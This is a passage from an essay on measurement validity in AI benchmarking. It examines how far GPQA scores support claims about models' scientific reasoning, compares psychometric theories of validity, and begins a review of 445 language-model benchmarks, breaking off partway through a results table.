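Much red teaming isn't meant to measure anything. A team looking only for kinds of failure nobody has thought of doesn't need a population or an estimator, though it still needs to be clear about what counts as a failure. The two conditions start to matter when someone counts the examples and compares the totals. If testers find 40 failures in one system and 10 in another, they may just have spent longer testing the first.

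## Starting from the claim: Salaudeen et al.

Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to decide what they are estimating before they test anything. But most people who rely on a benchmark score had no part in producing it. A hospital manager or a regulator usually has a published score and someone's claim about what it means, and needs to know whether the score supports the claim. *Measurement to Meaning*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is meant to help them decide.

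Salaudeen and colleagues start from a claim and work back to the evidence it needs, whereas Wallach and colleagues, like Adcock and Collier, start from a concept and work forward to a test. Salaudeen and colleagues don't object to that order for designing new tests. But nobody can build a new test for every claim, and there are already too many benchmarks to keep track of, so they think it is worth finding out what the existing ones can support.

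Their main point is that a poor measure of one thing may be a decent measure of something narrower. High accuracy on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, doesn't establish human-level reasoning. They think it is reasonable evidence that a system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because Olympiad problems often involve techniques of that kind. (The example is shakier than it looks. Contestants can solve Olympiad problems with school mathematics, and linear algebra is not a contest topic, so even this modest inference would need checking.)

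### Measurement, evaluation and claim

Salaudeen and colleagues use "evaluation" more narrowly than most researchers, who use it for the whole process of testing a system. In their terms, a measurement assigns a value to some property of a system, an evaluation interprets that value in a particular setting, and a claim is what someone then asserts or decides.

Suppose a team finds harmful outputs in 2% of its test conversations with a chatbot. The 2% is a measurement. If the conversations concern high-stakes medical advice, treating the 2% as information about the chatbot's safety in medicine is an evaluation. "This chatbot is ready for use in clinics" is a claim. The line between measurement and evaluation isn't very sharp, since someone had to interpret "harmful" before anyone could count. The gap between the 2% and the claim about clinics matters much more, because the people who make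 such claims often didn't run the test.

### Three questions about a claim

An evaluator first decides whether the claim is about an observable criterion or an abstract construct. If it is about a criterion, the evaluator checks whether the test measured that criterion. If the test measured a different one, the evaluator has to decide whether the score supports the claim directly or only through some construct. The table shows what follows from each answer, with examples that all start from a model's accuracy on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions.

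| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence needed most |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion that was measured | Accuracy on more questions of the same sort | Content and external |
| Another criterion, with a direct link | Accuracy on a PhD qualifying exam | Content, external and criterion |
| Another criterion, by way of constructs | Accuracy in medical diagnosis | Content, external and construct, plus evidence that the constructs are related |
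| A construct | General reasoning | All five kinds, above all construct |

Content and external validity matter for every claim, because a test has to cover the right material and its result has to hold where people intend to apply it. Consequential validity does too, since it depends on what people do with the result. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that every kind of validity is always necessary, but that some are trivially satisfied. For example, if the claim is about accuracy on certain questions and someone has measured that accuracy, there is no construct left to validate.

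The choice between a direct and an indirect link depends partly on the available evidence. If researchers had given both GPQA and a qualifying exam to many models and found that the scores rose together, an evaluator could predict one from the other without knowing what ability connects them. Without such a study, the evaluator has to argue that both tests draw on something like scientific reasoning, and support that claim for each test.

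### Multiple-choice science questions

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

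The narrowest claim Salaudeen and colleagues consider is that AI models can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three subjects. For content validity, they accept that experts wrote the questions and that the gap between expert and non-expert scores shows the questions require specialised knowledge. They would like someone to map the questions onto subfields, because the selection rules may have over- or under-represented some topics. For external validity, they accept that the format resembles academic exams, but nobody had compared the results with those of other multiple-choice science tests. They still judge the evidence reasonable overall.

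The word "accurately" needs a cut-off before anyone can check the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues mention in a footnote that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold is wrong for the purpose. A score of 65% would match the experts but might still be too low for a revision app that students trust.

Even this claim depends on how the evaluators run the test. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested 12 models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA benchmark, and at first limited each reply to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro often reached the limit before it gave an answer, so 103 of its replies were unreadable. Counting those as wrong gave it 82 out of 198, or 41%. On the 95 readable replies, it scored 86%. Retrying the failed questions raised its overall score to 81%, with the remaining unreadable replies still counted as wrong. The 41% was mostly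 a result of the token limit, so it was a poor measure of the model's ability in chemistry and physics.

### Scientific questions in general

A broader claim is that models can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields, whatever the field or format. Salaudeen and colleagues advise caution about this claim on all five kinds of validity. GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. Multiple choice may reward recognising an answer more than working one out. They found no evidence that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams or predict later performance. They suggest comparing the scores with performance on written exams, oral defences and research proposals.

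They count the experts' success as a strength because it provides an outside standard for checking the benchmark. This seems generous, since the gap between experts and non-experts shows that the questions separate people by training. Somebody who can answer a GPQA question on quantum chemistry has usually also learned to read the literature and run a calculation, but a model that answers it correctly may not be able to do either. The human results support using GPQA to compare people, but researchers would need results from models before using it to compare models.

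ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, provides an example of the missing evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the claim that ImageNet tests whether models learn visual features that transfer to other tasks. They judge the criterion evidence reasonable because researchers found that models' success on ImageNet predicted their success on other tasks after further training on those tasks.

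Some evidence of this sort has since appeared for GPQA. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of .886 between models' scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and a lower correlation of .649 between Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. We would expect this pattern if GPQA measures something specific to academic questions. But both academic tests consist of exam-style questions with known answers, so the correlation between them provides little evidence about open-ended work.

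Results from other fields are less encouraging. *FrontierMat* (2026) tests language models on problems from materials research, which GPQA doesn't cover, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% (95% interval 48.9% to 58.4%). This counts against the claim that models answer specialised questions accurately in any field, though the problems may well be above graduate level. It doesn't show that GPQA ranks models badly, because two tests can rank models identically even when one is much harder. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, went from 36.7% to 55.4% after training for the field. Specialised knowledge evidently matters a lot in materials science, and a score in biology, physics and chemistry won't show which models have it.

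### Medical diagnosis

Suppose a company wants to claim that a model with a high GPQA score will diagnose patients accurately. Diagnostic accuracy is a criterion, since doctors can compare a diagnosis with what the patient turned out to have. But GPQA contains no diagnoses, so unless the company directly compares GPQA scores with diagnostic accuracy, it has to infer scientific reasoning from GPQA accuracy, then medical reasoning from scientific reasoning, and then accurate diagnosis from medical reasoning.

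Salaudeen et al. don't object to defining reasoning as scientific reasoning and testing it with GPQA, although they think GPQA tests it insufficiently. To draw a conclusion about medicine, the company would need to show that GPQA covers the parts of reasoning that matter in medical decisions. It would also need evidence that GPQA scores and diagnostic scores vary together because they reflect the same underlying ability, and Salaudeen et al. suggest using statistical models of latent traits for this. Without this evidence, they consider GPQA-based claims that AI outperforms doctors unverified.

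An invented calculation shows how quickly such a chain weakens. Suppose that GPQA accuracy correlates .8 with scientific reasoning, scientific reasoning correlates .7 with medical reasoning, and medical reasoning correlates .8 with accurate diagnosis. If the relations are linear and nothing else connects the two ends, the correlation between GPQA and diagnosis is

*0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45*

and GPQA accounts for about 20% of the variation in diagnostic accuracy (0.45 squared). Each link looks strong, and the prediction is still poor.

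People tend to assume the middle link without noticing, and it can fail between activities that look closely related. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models that are good at reasoning about science are not reliably good at forecasting it. The company would do better to test the model on a few hundred past cases with confirmed diagnoses. Salaudeen and colleagues also prefer direct measurement where it is possible. Indirect evidence is mainly useful when the outcome is too expensive, too dangerous or too far in the future to observe.

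### General reasoning

The broadest claim is that models can reason in general. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that GPQA covers several disciplines, that its questions require some reasoning as well as recall, and that models that do well on it also do well on other structured question-answering tasks. They consider this evidence far from enough. Nobody had compared GPQA scores with established reasoning tests, such as the logic sections of law-school admission exams, or checked whether high scorers also do well on logic puzzles, mathematical proofs or philosophical arguments.

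A score also doesn't show how much of it comes from reasoning and how much from memory. GPQA's creators tried to deal with this by testing the questions on non-experts who could search the web, to check that looking things up was not enough. But the non-experts had limited time, whereas a model may have seen similar questions in training. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest factor analysis, which uses correlations among scores to estimate how many separate abilities they reflect.

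Their ratings for three of the claims are below. They didn't rate the claim about diagnosis. "Reasonable" means the evidence deals with the obvious risks. For brevity, they used only evidence from GPQA's own paper.

| Claim | Content | Criterion | Construct | External | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable (not needed) | Reasonable | Caution |
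| Models can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution |
| Models can reason in general | Caution | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Caution |

Developers sometimes make claims beyond the top row. For example, Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a results table in which Anthropic presented GPQA as a test of graduate-level reasoning. GPQA accuracy isn't good evidence for the claim in the bottom row, though that claim may well be true of current models and people may have good evidence for it from elsewhere.

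### What happens near the ceiling

When GPQA came out, a system based on GPT-4 scored 39%. In December 2025 R&D World collected the developers' own figures for GPQA Diamond: 93.8% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a growth curve to the best scores over time and estimated a ceiling of 92%, which two of those models had already passed. By October 2026 Artificial Analysis' testing methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, listed GPQA Diamond among its "Legacy Evaluations".

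The 93.8% and the experts' 65% come from different sets of questions, so comparing them doesn't show that models are far better than experts. The 65% is for the whole benchmark, while GPQA Diamond contains only questions that both validating experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those experts therefore scored 100% on GPQA Diamond. New experts would presumably score lower, but one can't work out how much lower from the 65%.

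Salaudeen et al. repeatedly counted the gap between AI and experts as a strength, because it made the benchmark more credible and discouraged people from overstating what AI could do. High scores close that gap and so remove some of the evidence they relied on. Salaudeen et al. also warned that high accuracy might lead people to credit models with real expertise, and models have now reached high accuracy. Their "caution" for consequential validity was probably right in early 2025 but looks a little lenient today.

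The narrow claim fares better. A model with 93% is plainly good at questions like these, provided that it hadn't already seen the answers, and the questions have been public since 2023. Claims that one model is better than another are in more trouble. The difference between 91.9% and 93.8% is about four questions. If the 198 questions stand for a wider universe of similar ones, the standard error for a score of 93% is

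*√(0.93 × 0.07 / 198) ≈ 1.8 percentage points*

so the 95% interval is roughly 89% to 97%, which takes in most of the leading models.

Near-ceiling scores also make the missing studies harder to carry out. Salaudeen and colleagues list "restricted range" among the risks to criterion validity, meaning that researchers can't detect a relationship if all the scores are alike. Let *r* be the correlation between GPQA and some outcome across all models, and *u* the spread of GPQA scores among the best models as a fraction of the spread among all of them. If the relation is linear, with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the best models is

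*r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)*

With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation falls to about 0.32. A researcher who tested only the newest models might conclude that GPQA scores predict very little, even though the underlying relation had not changed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that factor analysis has the same problem, because it needs variation in the scores. Researchers can include older models to restore the variation, but then much of what they learn is about those older models.

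GPQA scores still showed some variation, at least in spring 2026. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* found that the five models with the best SWE-bench scores were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on that benchmark but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA.

Evaluators have mostly responded by changing the test. For the science part of its October 2026 index, Artificial Analysis (2026) uses 70 research tasks that models carry out in a computer terminal and a private set of 40 hard questions from the CritPt benchmark. These tasks are closer to what scientists do, so success on them should support a claim about research better than multiple choice did. Another option is to estimate each model's ability on a scale with no fixed top. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) puts GPT-4 at −0.91 in science and the much newer Qwen3.5 at 1.48. Such a scale leaves room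 for higher scores, but "ability in science" is a construct, so reporting a number for it moves the claim from the easiest row of the table of routes to the hardest.

### The debt to Lissitz and Samuelsen

Salaudeen and colleagues' way of sorting claims assumes that some kinds of validity are not part of construct validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick championed the opposite view, that they all are, and it was dominant in educational testing by the 1990s. The education researchers Lissitz and Samuelsen challenged Messick's view in *A Suggested Change in Terminology and Emphasis Regarding Validity and Education* (2007). They argued that it hides differences among the uses of tests and in the evidence each use requires, and that it leads people to undervalue a test that simply works.

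They distinguish between judging whether a test is useful for a practical decision, whether it supports a theory, and what effects its use has. These correspond fairly closely to criterion claims, construct claims and consequences in Salaudeen and colleagues' framework. For example, the SAT, the American college entrance test, predicts college grades, and an admissions office can use it for that purpose without settling whether it measures intelligence. Similarly, if Olympiad scores predicted scores on textbook algebra, an evaluator could rely on the prediction while psychologists continued to argue about mathematical reasoning.

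This is attractive, but it is riskier with AI than with students. A correlation that nobody understands can disappear when circumstances change, and developers change their models constantly. Suppose that GPQA scores predict exam scores across this year's models because both depend on broad scientific knowledge. If a developer then trains a new model on thousands of GPQA-style questions, its GPQA score may jump while its exam score stays the same. An evaluator who knew why the correlation existed could have predicted this. Someone relying on usefulness alone would have to recheck the prediction with each generation of models. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for repeated checks, but could emphasize this danger more.

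*Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), a reply to Lissitz and Samuelsen, accepts that developers may interpret a test narrowly, as showing how well people do some kind of task. But it argues that they should then label the test accordingly, because a narrow definition can't support a richer interpretation. For AI, this would mean labeling GPQA "graduate-level science questions, multiple choice" in a results table. The shorter label "graduate-level reasoning" leads readers to the claim with the least support.

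Salaudeen and colleagues may not have needed to break with the unified view to get their practical result. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard (2016) defends a broad definition of validity against the complaint that it is too big to use. She points to Michael Kane's "validity argument" approach, in which researchers identify the claims most critical to investigate and start with those. Someone following Kane could also decide that a claim about multiple-choice accuracy needs little construct evidence.

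### From a claim to a decision

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend five steps for anyone who has to act on a claim. The people involved first agree on how much risk they will accept. Next, they define the scope of the claim, marking where the evidence is weak, moderate or strong and which risks remain open. They then adjust the standard of evidence to the harm a mistake could do. Developers, subject experts, outside auditors and others review the claim together. Finally, they record the decision and the reasons for it, and publish both.

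The record should put the decision into one of three classes: the evidence meets the agreed risk tolerance; specific gaps remain, with a plan to contain them and a date for review; or the evidence is inadequate and someone has to collect more. Each follow-up task should have a named owner.

The same claim and evidence can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a puzzle-game company and a hospital both claim that a model reasons well, based on its GPQA score, and both want to use it. The game company could probably go ahead, since the worst result is a bad hint. The hospital wants the model to decide which patients to see first, so it would need strict conditions and an independent replication before accepting the claim.

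Deciding first how much risk to tolerate is sensible, for the same reason that *Measurement as Bricolage* recommends setting minimum standards in advance. But Salaudeen and colleagues don't explain how to combine strong content evidence with weak criterion evidence, or what happens when the reviewers disagree. A company that wants to release a product also decides whom to invite to the review. Publishing the reasons is probably the most useful safeguard, because it lets people who weren't invited object.

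### How far to trust the ratings

Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, and two of their case studies show that this matters. They rate consequential validity as "caution" for the claim that GPQA shows general reasoning, but as "insufficient" for the claim that ImageNet shows overall visual understanding. Yet they describe nearly the same danger in both cases, that people will mistake a high score for a much broader ability. They don't explain the difference in ratings, though there may be a good reason for it.

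A claim's wording can also change while its rating stays the same. In Salaudeen et al.'s summary table, the claim is that models show general reasoning abilities "that can transfer beyond current human specialization". This is considerably stronger than the claim in the detailed case study, which refers only to general reasoning abilities.

Some of this is unavoidable. The testing specialist Gregory Cizek writes that equally qualified evaluators can reach different conclusions even from a thorough validation, because their beliefs and values affect how they see the evidence. But researchers could measure the size of the problem by having several teams rate the same 20 claims independently and checking how often they agree. Agreement is unlikely to be very high on a three-point scale with no scoring guide. If the teams agreed about "insufficient" and disagreed about the rest, the ratings would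 still be useful for stopping the worst claims.

The opening question, whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct, can also be hard to answer. Salaudeen and colleagues treat "accuracy on graduate-level questions in specialised scientific domains" as a criterion. But no list of such questions exists, and someone has to decide which fields count and what makes a question graduate-level. In their own case study, the object of this claim is "domain-specific scientific competency", which sounds like a construct. A developer who wanted an easier standard could describe almost any construct as accuracy on some loosely defined set of tasks. To prevent that, evaluators would need the kind of explicit definition that Wallach and colleagues ask for, so the two frameworks work better together than alone.

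A more serious limitation is that every route through a construct requires a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to things people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that such maps often don't exist for AI, and they leave the details of making one to others. Their only worked example comes from the Wechsler test of human intelligence, which measures working memory with an arithmetic test and fluid reasoning with matrix puzzles. They warn that this breakdown may not apply to machines.

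Without a map, an evaluator can't complete the argument from GPQA scores to reasoning ability to medical diagnosis, or say which tests a measure of general reasoning should agree with. The framework is therefore much more useful for showing that a broad claim lacks support than for helping anyone supply it. It is still worth using, because most published claims have never had even this much scrutiny, and a developer who can't support a claim about "reasoning" can usually support a narrower one. But someone who needs to know whether a model reasons well, and can't observe the outcomes directly, will have to build part of the map first.

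## Which theory of validity should AI evaluation use?

The idea of such a map comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Later theorists rejected it or gave it a smaller role, and AI researchers have borrowed from several of them at once. Jacobs and Wallach follow Messick in putting nearly every kind of evidence under construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues combine networks with ideas from Messick's critics. Mixing theories can cause confusion because a benchmark can be valid under one and invalid under another.

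A hypothetical benchmark of 500 sequence puzzles can show how the theories differ. In one puzzle, the solver must find the number that follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer is 21, the sum of the previous two numbers. The benchmark's makers say that it measures reasoning.

### Meaning from a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl wrote about tests of constructs such as anxiety, for which psychologists had no outside standard to check the scores against. They held that saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Together these laws form the nomological network, from the Greek *nomos*, "law".

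In their illustration, a psychologist thinks a test measures proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, .55 with how much his thinking worsens when he is given painful electric shocks, and .68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, so the psychologist can be fairly confident that the test doesn't measure academic ambition. No single correlation is enough to show that the test measures anxiety, but the pattern fits what psychologists believe about anxiety.

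The makers of the puzzle benchmark would similarly have to say what should correlate with reasoning and what shouldn't, and then check. Cronbach and Meehl also suggest studying the effects of coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. A developer could train a model on thousands of sequence puzzles and see whether it also gets better at logic and planning.

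They also show how to put rough limits on a construct's share of the variation in scores. Suppose the makers define reasoning as independent of factual knowledge, and puzzle scores correlate .40 with a knowledge test. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation (.40 squared) is unrelated to reasoning, so reasoning's share is at most 84%. If the scores also correlate .60 with a planning task that partly reflects reasoning, a tentative lower limit for reasoning's share is 36% (.60 squared). The lower limit is tentative because the puzzles and the planning task might have something else in common, such as rewarding models that follow instructions closely.

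All of this depends on people accepting the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the one with the broader definition that a test works and the other that it doesn't.

### An argument from score to decision

Messick set out his theory in 1989 and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He treats validity as a single overall judgment about both how people interpret scores and how they act on them. Some of the evidence still comes from nomological networks, but it also comes from studies of how people arrive at their answers and what happens when institutions use the test.

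Messick describes two main ways for a test to go wrong. It can leave out important parts of the construct, as the puzzle benchmark does if reasoning includes planning or weighing evidence. Its scores can also reflect something irrelevant to the construct. One of his examples is a test of sight-reading in which some musicians already know the piece. A model that saw the puzzles in training has the same advantage.

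Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a more practical procedure, in which an evaluator writes down every inference between the test answers and the final decision and judges how plausible each one is. Brennan (2013), in a commentary on Kane's paper, lists four typical inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a law firm wants to use the puzzle scores to choose a model for drafting contracts. The firm would need to ask whether 21 is the only defensible answer to the example (mathematicians can justify others), whether the model would do as well on new puzzles, whether models that do well on puzzles also reason soundly about contracts, and whether the score is a sensible basis for the choice.

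The inference from puzzles to contracts is clearly the weakest, and in Kane's view more ambitious claims need more support.

### A property that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject both of these approaches in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has discovered it, and validation is the separate activity of gathering evidence. Borsboom makes the case at greater length in a dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003).

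Borsboom's best argument is that a test can correlate perfectly with an attribute without measuring it. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the size of the discharge and how far away it is, but somebody who measures the thunder hasn't measured the lightning. Borsboom also objects to calling interpretations, rather than tests, valid, and invents a "number test" whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" is well supported, yet nobody would call the test valid.

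The puzzle benchmark is valid, then, only if reasoning is a real property in which models differ and those differences affect the scores. Nobody knows yet whether it meets these conditions. To find out, researchers would have to study how the models reach their answers, because more correlations with other tests wouldn't settle the question.

Borsboom treats validity as all or nothing, and leaves how well a test measures to other parts of test theory. If memorized answers explained 95% of the differences in puzzle scores and reasoning explained 5%, the benchmark would still be valid on this view, though very inaccurate, so a developer who heard only that it was valid would be badly misled.

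The table applies the theories to the puzzle benchmark in four situations.

| Situation | Cronbach and Meehl | Messick and Kane | Borsboom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores show every predicted correlation, but only because of differences in training data | Supported, until some new prediction fails | Doubtful until evaluators rule out training data as the explanation | Invalid |
| Researchers find that reasoning produces the scores, but nobody has compared them with other tests | Mostly untested | Good evidence about meaning, none yet about use | Valid |
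| Some models saw a tenth of the puzzles in training | Weaker support | Weaker support | Valid if reasoning still causes some of the differences, but less accurate |
| The scores reflect reasoning, but a firm that relies on them harms its clients | No bearing on what the scores measure | The interpretation may stand, but the use may not | Valid |

### Whether consequences belong to validity

The last row has long been disputed in educational testing. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "What do these scores mean?" and "Should anyone use them for this purpose?" need different evidence, and that nobody can combine the answers into one judgment. Messick's definition calls for combining them, but Cizek says nobody ever has. In his example from medicine, whether a high reading on a blood test accurately indicates prostate cancer is a separate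 question from whether the treatment that follows does any good.

Borsboom gives an example where the goals conflict. A medical programme uses an intelligence test to select students from several ethnic groups. If the test measures intelligence equally well in every group, the same score will generally predict different later performance in different groups. The programme can then set separate pass marks, say 115 and 120, which many people would consider unfair, or keep one pass mark and select students less well. An overall verdict on the test's "validity" would hide this choice.

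Messick holds that harm counts against validity only when it comes from a flaw in the test, a narrower position than his critics sometimes imply. Cizek accepts something similar as a rare exception. He describes an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line, and the women did better because the line was so close that the men's longer arms got in the way. The men's failures showed that the test of packing speed was partly a test of arm length. Kane insists that evaluators study consequences, but he also says that rejecting a use needn't discredit the interpretation behind it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology, although Shepard has a practical reason for using "validity" broadly, because people design tests for particular purposes and validation should therefore cover those purposes and any unintended effects.

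The exception is probably more common in AI. If customers choose models by their puzzle scores, developers have a reason to train on similar puzzles, and the scores may rise without any improvement in reasoning. This consequence of using the test changes what the scores mean, while consequences such as lost jobs or bad contracts usually don't. Evaluators could keep Cizek's two questions separate, but they would still have to watch for consequences that change the meaning of the scores.

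### The case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (March 2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that researchers who test language models should return to Cronbach and Meehl's theory of construct validity. In his view, someone who hears that a model is good at reasoning will assume what they would assume about a person, such as that it can handle a complex legal case and probably has a good memory. A benchmark maker who uses the word therefore needs to define this wider pattern of abilities and then collect evidence for it.

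Freiesleben objects that Borsboom's theory requires too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than just behave as if it did. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris. A strict follower of Borsboom might conclude that nobody should attribute capabilities to models, but Freiesleben thinks we would then lose a useful way to describe and predict what models do. A less strict follower might say that a capability is just a kind of behaviour, but a model's behaviour on reasoning tasks doesn't cause its behaviour on other tasks. That leaves only correlations, which makes this version of Borsboom's theory in effect a network theory.

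This seems right about the present evidence but a little unfair to Borsboom, whose theory requires only that differences between models' reasoning cause differences in their scores. In one respect, his theory suits models better than people, because researchers can alter a model and test it again. If they weakened its reasoning and its puzzle scores fell while its factual knowledge stayed the same, that would be better evidence of causation than a correlation. But they would need a way other than the puzzles to tell that they had weakened its reasoning.

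Freiesleben argues that Messick and Kane focus on what people infer from a score and say too little about what the construct is. He also thinks that once validity covers ethics and practical effects, it is hard to tell where anyone has established that a test measures the right thing. The first objection has some merit, since the law firm could examine its four inferences and never define reasoning. But Freiesleben acknowledges that Kane also thinks claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network. The objection is therefore a better reason to add a network to Kane's procedure than to choose between them. Freiesleben also notes that researchers have used the inferential approach for narrower targets such as weather forecasting, so the "requires" in his title applies to broad capabilities.

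### What a network would look like

The Wechsler intelligence scales, which Salaudeen and colleagues use as their example, illustrate the kind of network psychologists have built for people. Besides the arithmetic and matrix tests they mention, each scale has short tests of other abilities, such as vocabulary questions for verbal comprehension and timed symbol-matching for processing speed. The network includes the expected relations among these tests and abilities. Two tests of one ability should correlate more closely with each other than with tests of a different ability, and the abilities should correlate moderately, which is the basis for an overall IQ. The network also includes expected relations with measures outside the test, such as school results.

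Freiesleben builds on a more general theory, named after the psychologists Cattell, Horn and Carroll. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and one general factor at the top. He proposes that evaluators first write down such a network, including each task's weight in each capability, and then build a benchmark for every task. For sequence continuation, they would check that the puzzles are representative, that scores agree with those on an independently built set of puzzles, and that scores predict any practical outcome of interest, such as filling in tax forms correctly.

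Next, they would calculate a reasoning score as a weighted average of scores on sequences, logic, planning and so on, and compare it with scores for the other capabilities. The table shows some of the links they might test.

| Link | What a network based on people predicts | What would cause concern in models |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence puzzles and a second set of sequence puzzles | Very close agreement | Models do well only on the older, public set |
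| Reasoning and working memory | A positive correlation | The best reasoners have no better working memory than the rest |
| Reasoning and emotional intelligence | Little or no correlation | The two rise and fall together |

Finally, evaluators would deal with any conflicts between the predictions and the results. Such conflicts are likely. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which doesn't fit the human pattern.

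On this approach, the invented puzzle benchmark is at most one part of a reasoning benchmark. Its makers could keep it and relabel it "sequence continuation".

### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody has a network of this kind for AI systems. Psychologists have often worked without one too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Borsboom considers the problem fatal because psychological theories are too loose to rule out alternatives. If intelligence is whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, many other things fit the description.

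Cronbach and Meehl admitted that their networks were vague, but thought that researchers could begin with a rough one and improve it. For example, people first judged temperature by touch. They found that a column of mercury agreed roughly with touch and gave more regular results, and a theory of heat later explained why. By then the thermometer had become the standard, and touch was considered unreliable. This is a good reply to the complaint that no network exists yet, though it doesn't guarantee that the same process will work for "reasoning".

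Freiesleben replies to Borsboom that research on language suggests people can often identify a term by its relations to other terms. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because telling words apart by how people use them is much easier than telling abilities apart by how test scores correlate. His better reply is that psychologists can't make the same people sit dozens of tests, whereas evaluators can easily run another benchmark on the same models, so networks for AI could be far more detailed than the ones Borsboom criticized.

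Adding benchmarks doesn't increase the number of models, however. If reasoning and working memory correlate .60 across 25 models, the 95% interval runs from about .27 to .80, so the relation could be weak or very strong. For an observed correlation of zero, the interval runs from about −.40 to .40, so evaluators could hardly confirm that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated. These intervals also assume that the models are independent, but many come from the same few companies and were trained on much of the same text. Researchers have only recently begun to test statistically whether benchmark scores separate into distinct abilities at all.

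Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a prediction fails, which is hard. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was badly designed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is a reasonable starting point, but evaluators who always blamed the benchmark could never discover that the human theory doesn't fit. Cronbach and Meehl offer some protection by requiring anyone who changes the test or the network to try the new version on fresh data.

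The most serious objection is that abilities established in people may not exist in models. Mental arithmetic tests working memory because people have to hold the figures in their heads. A model that writes out every step doesn't have to, so the same sums may test something else. Models may also have no single ability that underlies performance on sequences, logic and planning, as reasoning is supposed to in people.

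Wallach and colleagues reply that evaluators can use the methods of social science without using its tests for people. Asking whether two measures of a construct agree makes sense for a model, even if giving it the Wechsler scales doesn't. This answers the objection for their own framework, because the definition of demeaning text doesn't depend on any theory of the human mind. Freiesleben agrees that human tests are risky, partly because the tests may be in models' training data. But he borrows a theory of the human mind as well as the methods, so he needs a further defence.

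He defends starting with the human network because it is the best supported and keeps technical terms close to their everyday meaning, and he says researchers can revise it for models later. The last two points conflict, because on Cronbach and Meehl's view, changing the network changes what the word means. If the revised network no longer linked reasoning to working memory, "this model reasons well" would be true in the new sense but would mislead anyone who understood it in the ordinary one. Evaluators would then do better to choose a new word or say which of the usual expectations don't hold.

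## What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks, and a test of medical exams

Benchmark makers need some evidence that their scores support their claims, whichever theory of validity they prefer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often they provide it. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. 29 experts excluded another 77 and coded the remaining 445.

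The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering how it defines the "phenomenon" (their word for a construct) it tries to measure, where its test items come from, how it scores answers, and what it claims. One expert coded each paper, and a second independently coded a random sample of 46. The last column of the table gives their agreement as a kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

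| What the experts looked for | Share of papers | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% | .07 |
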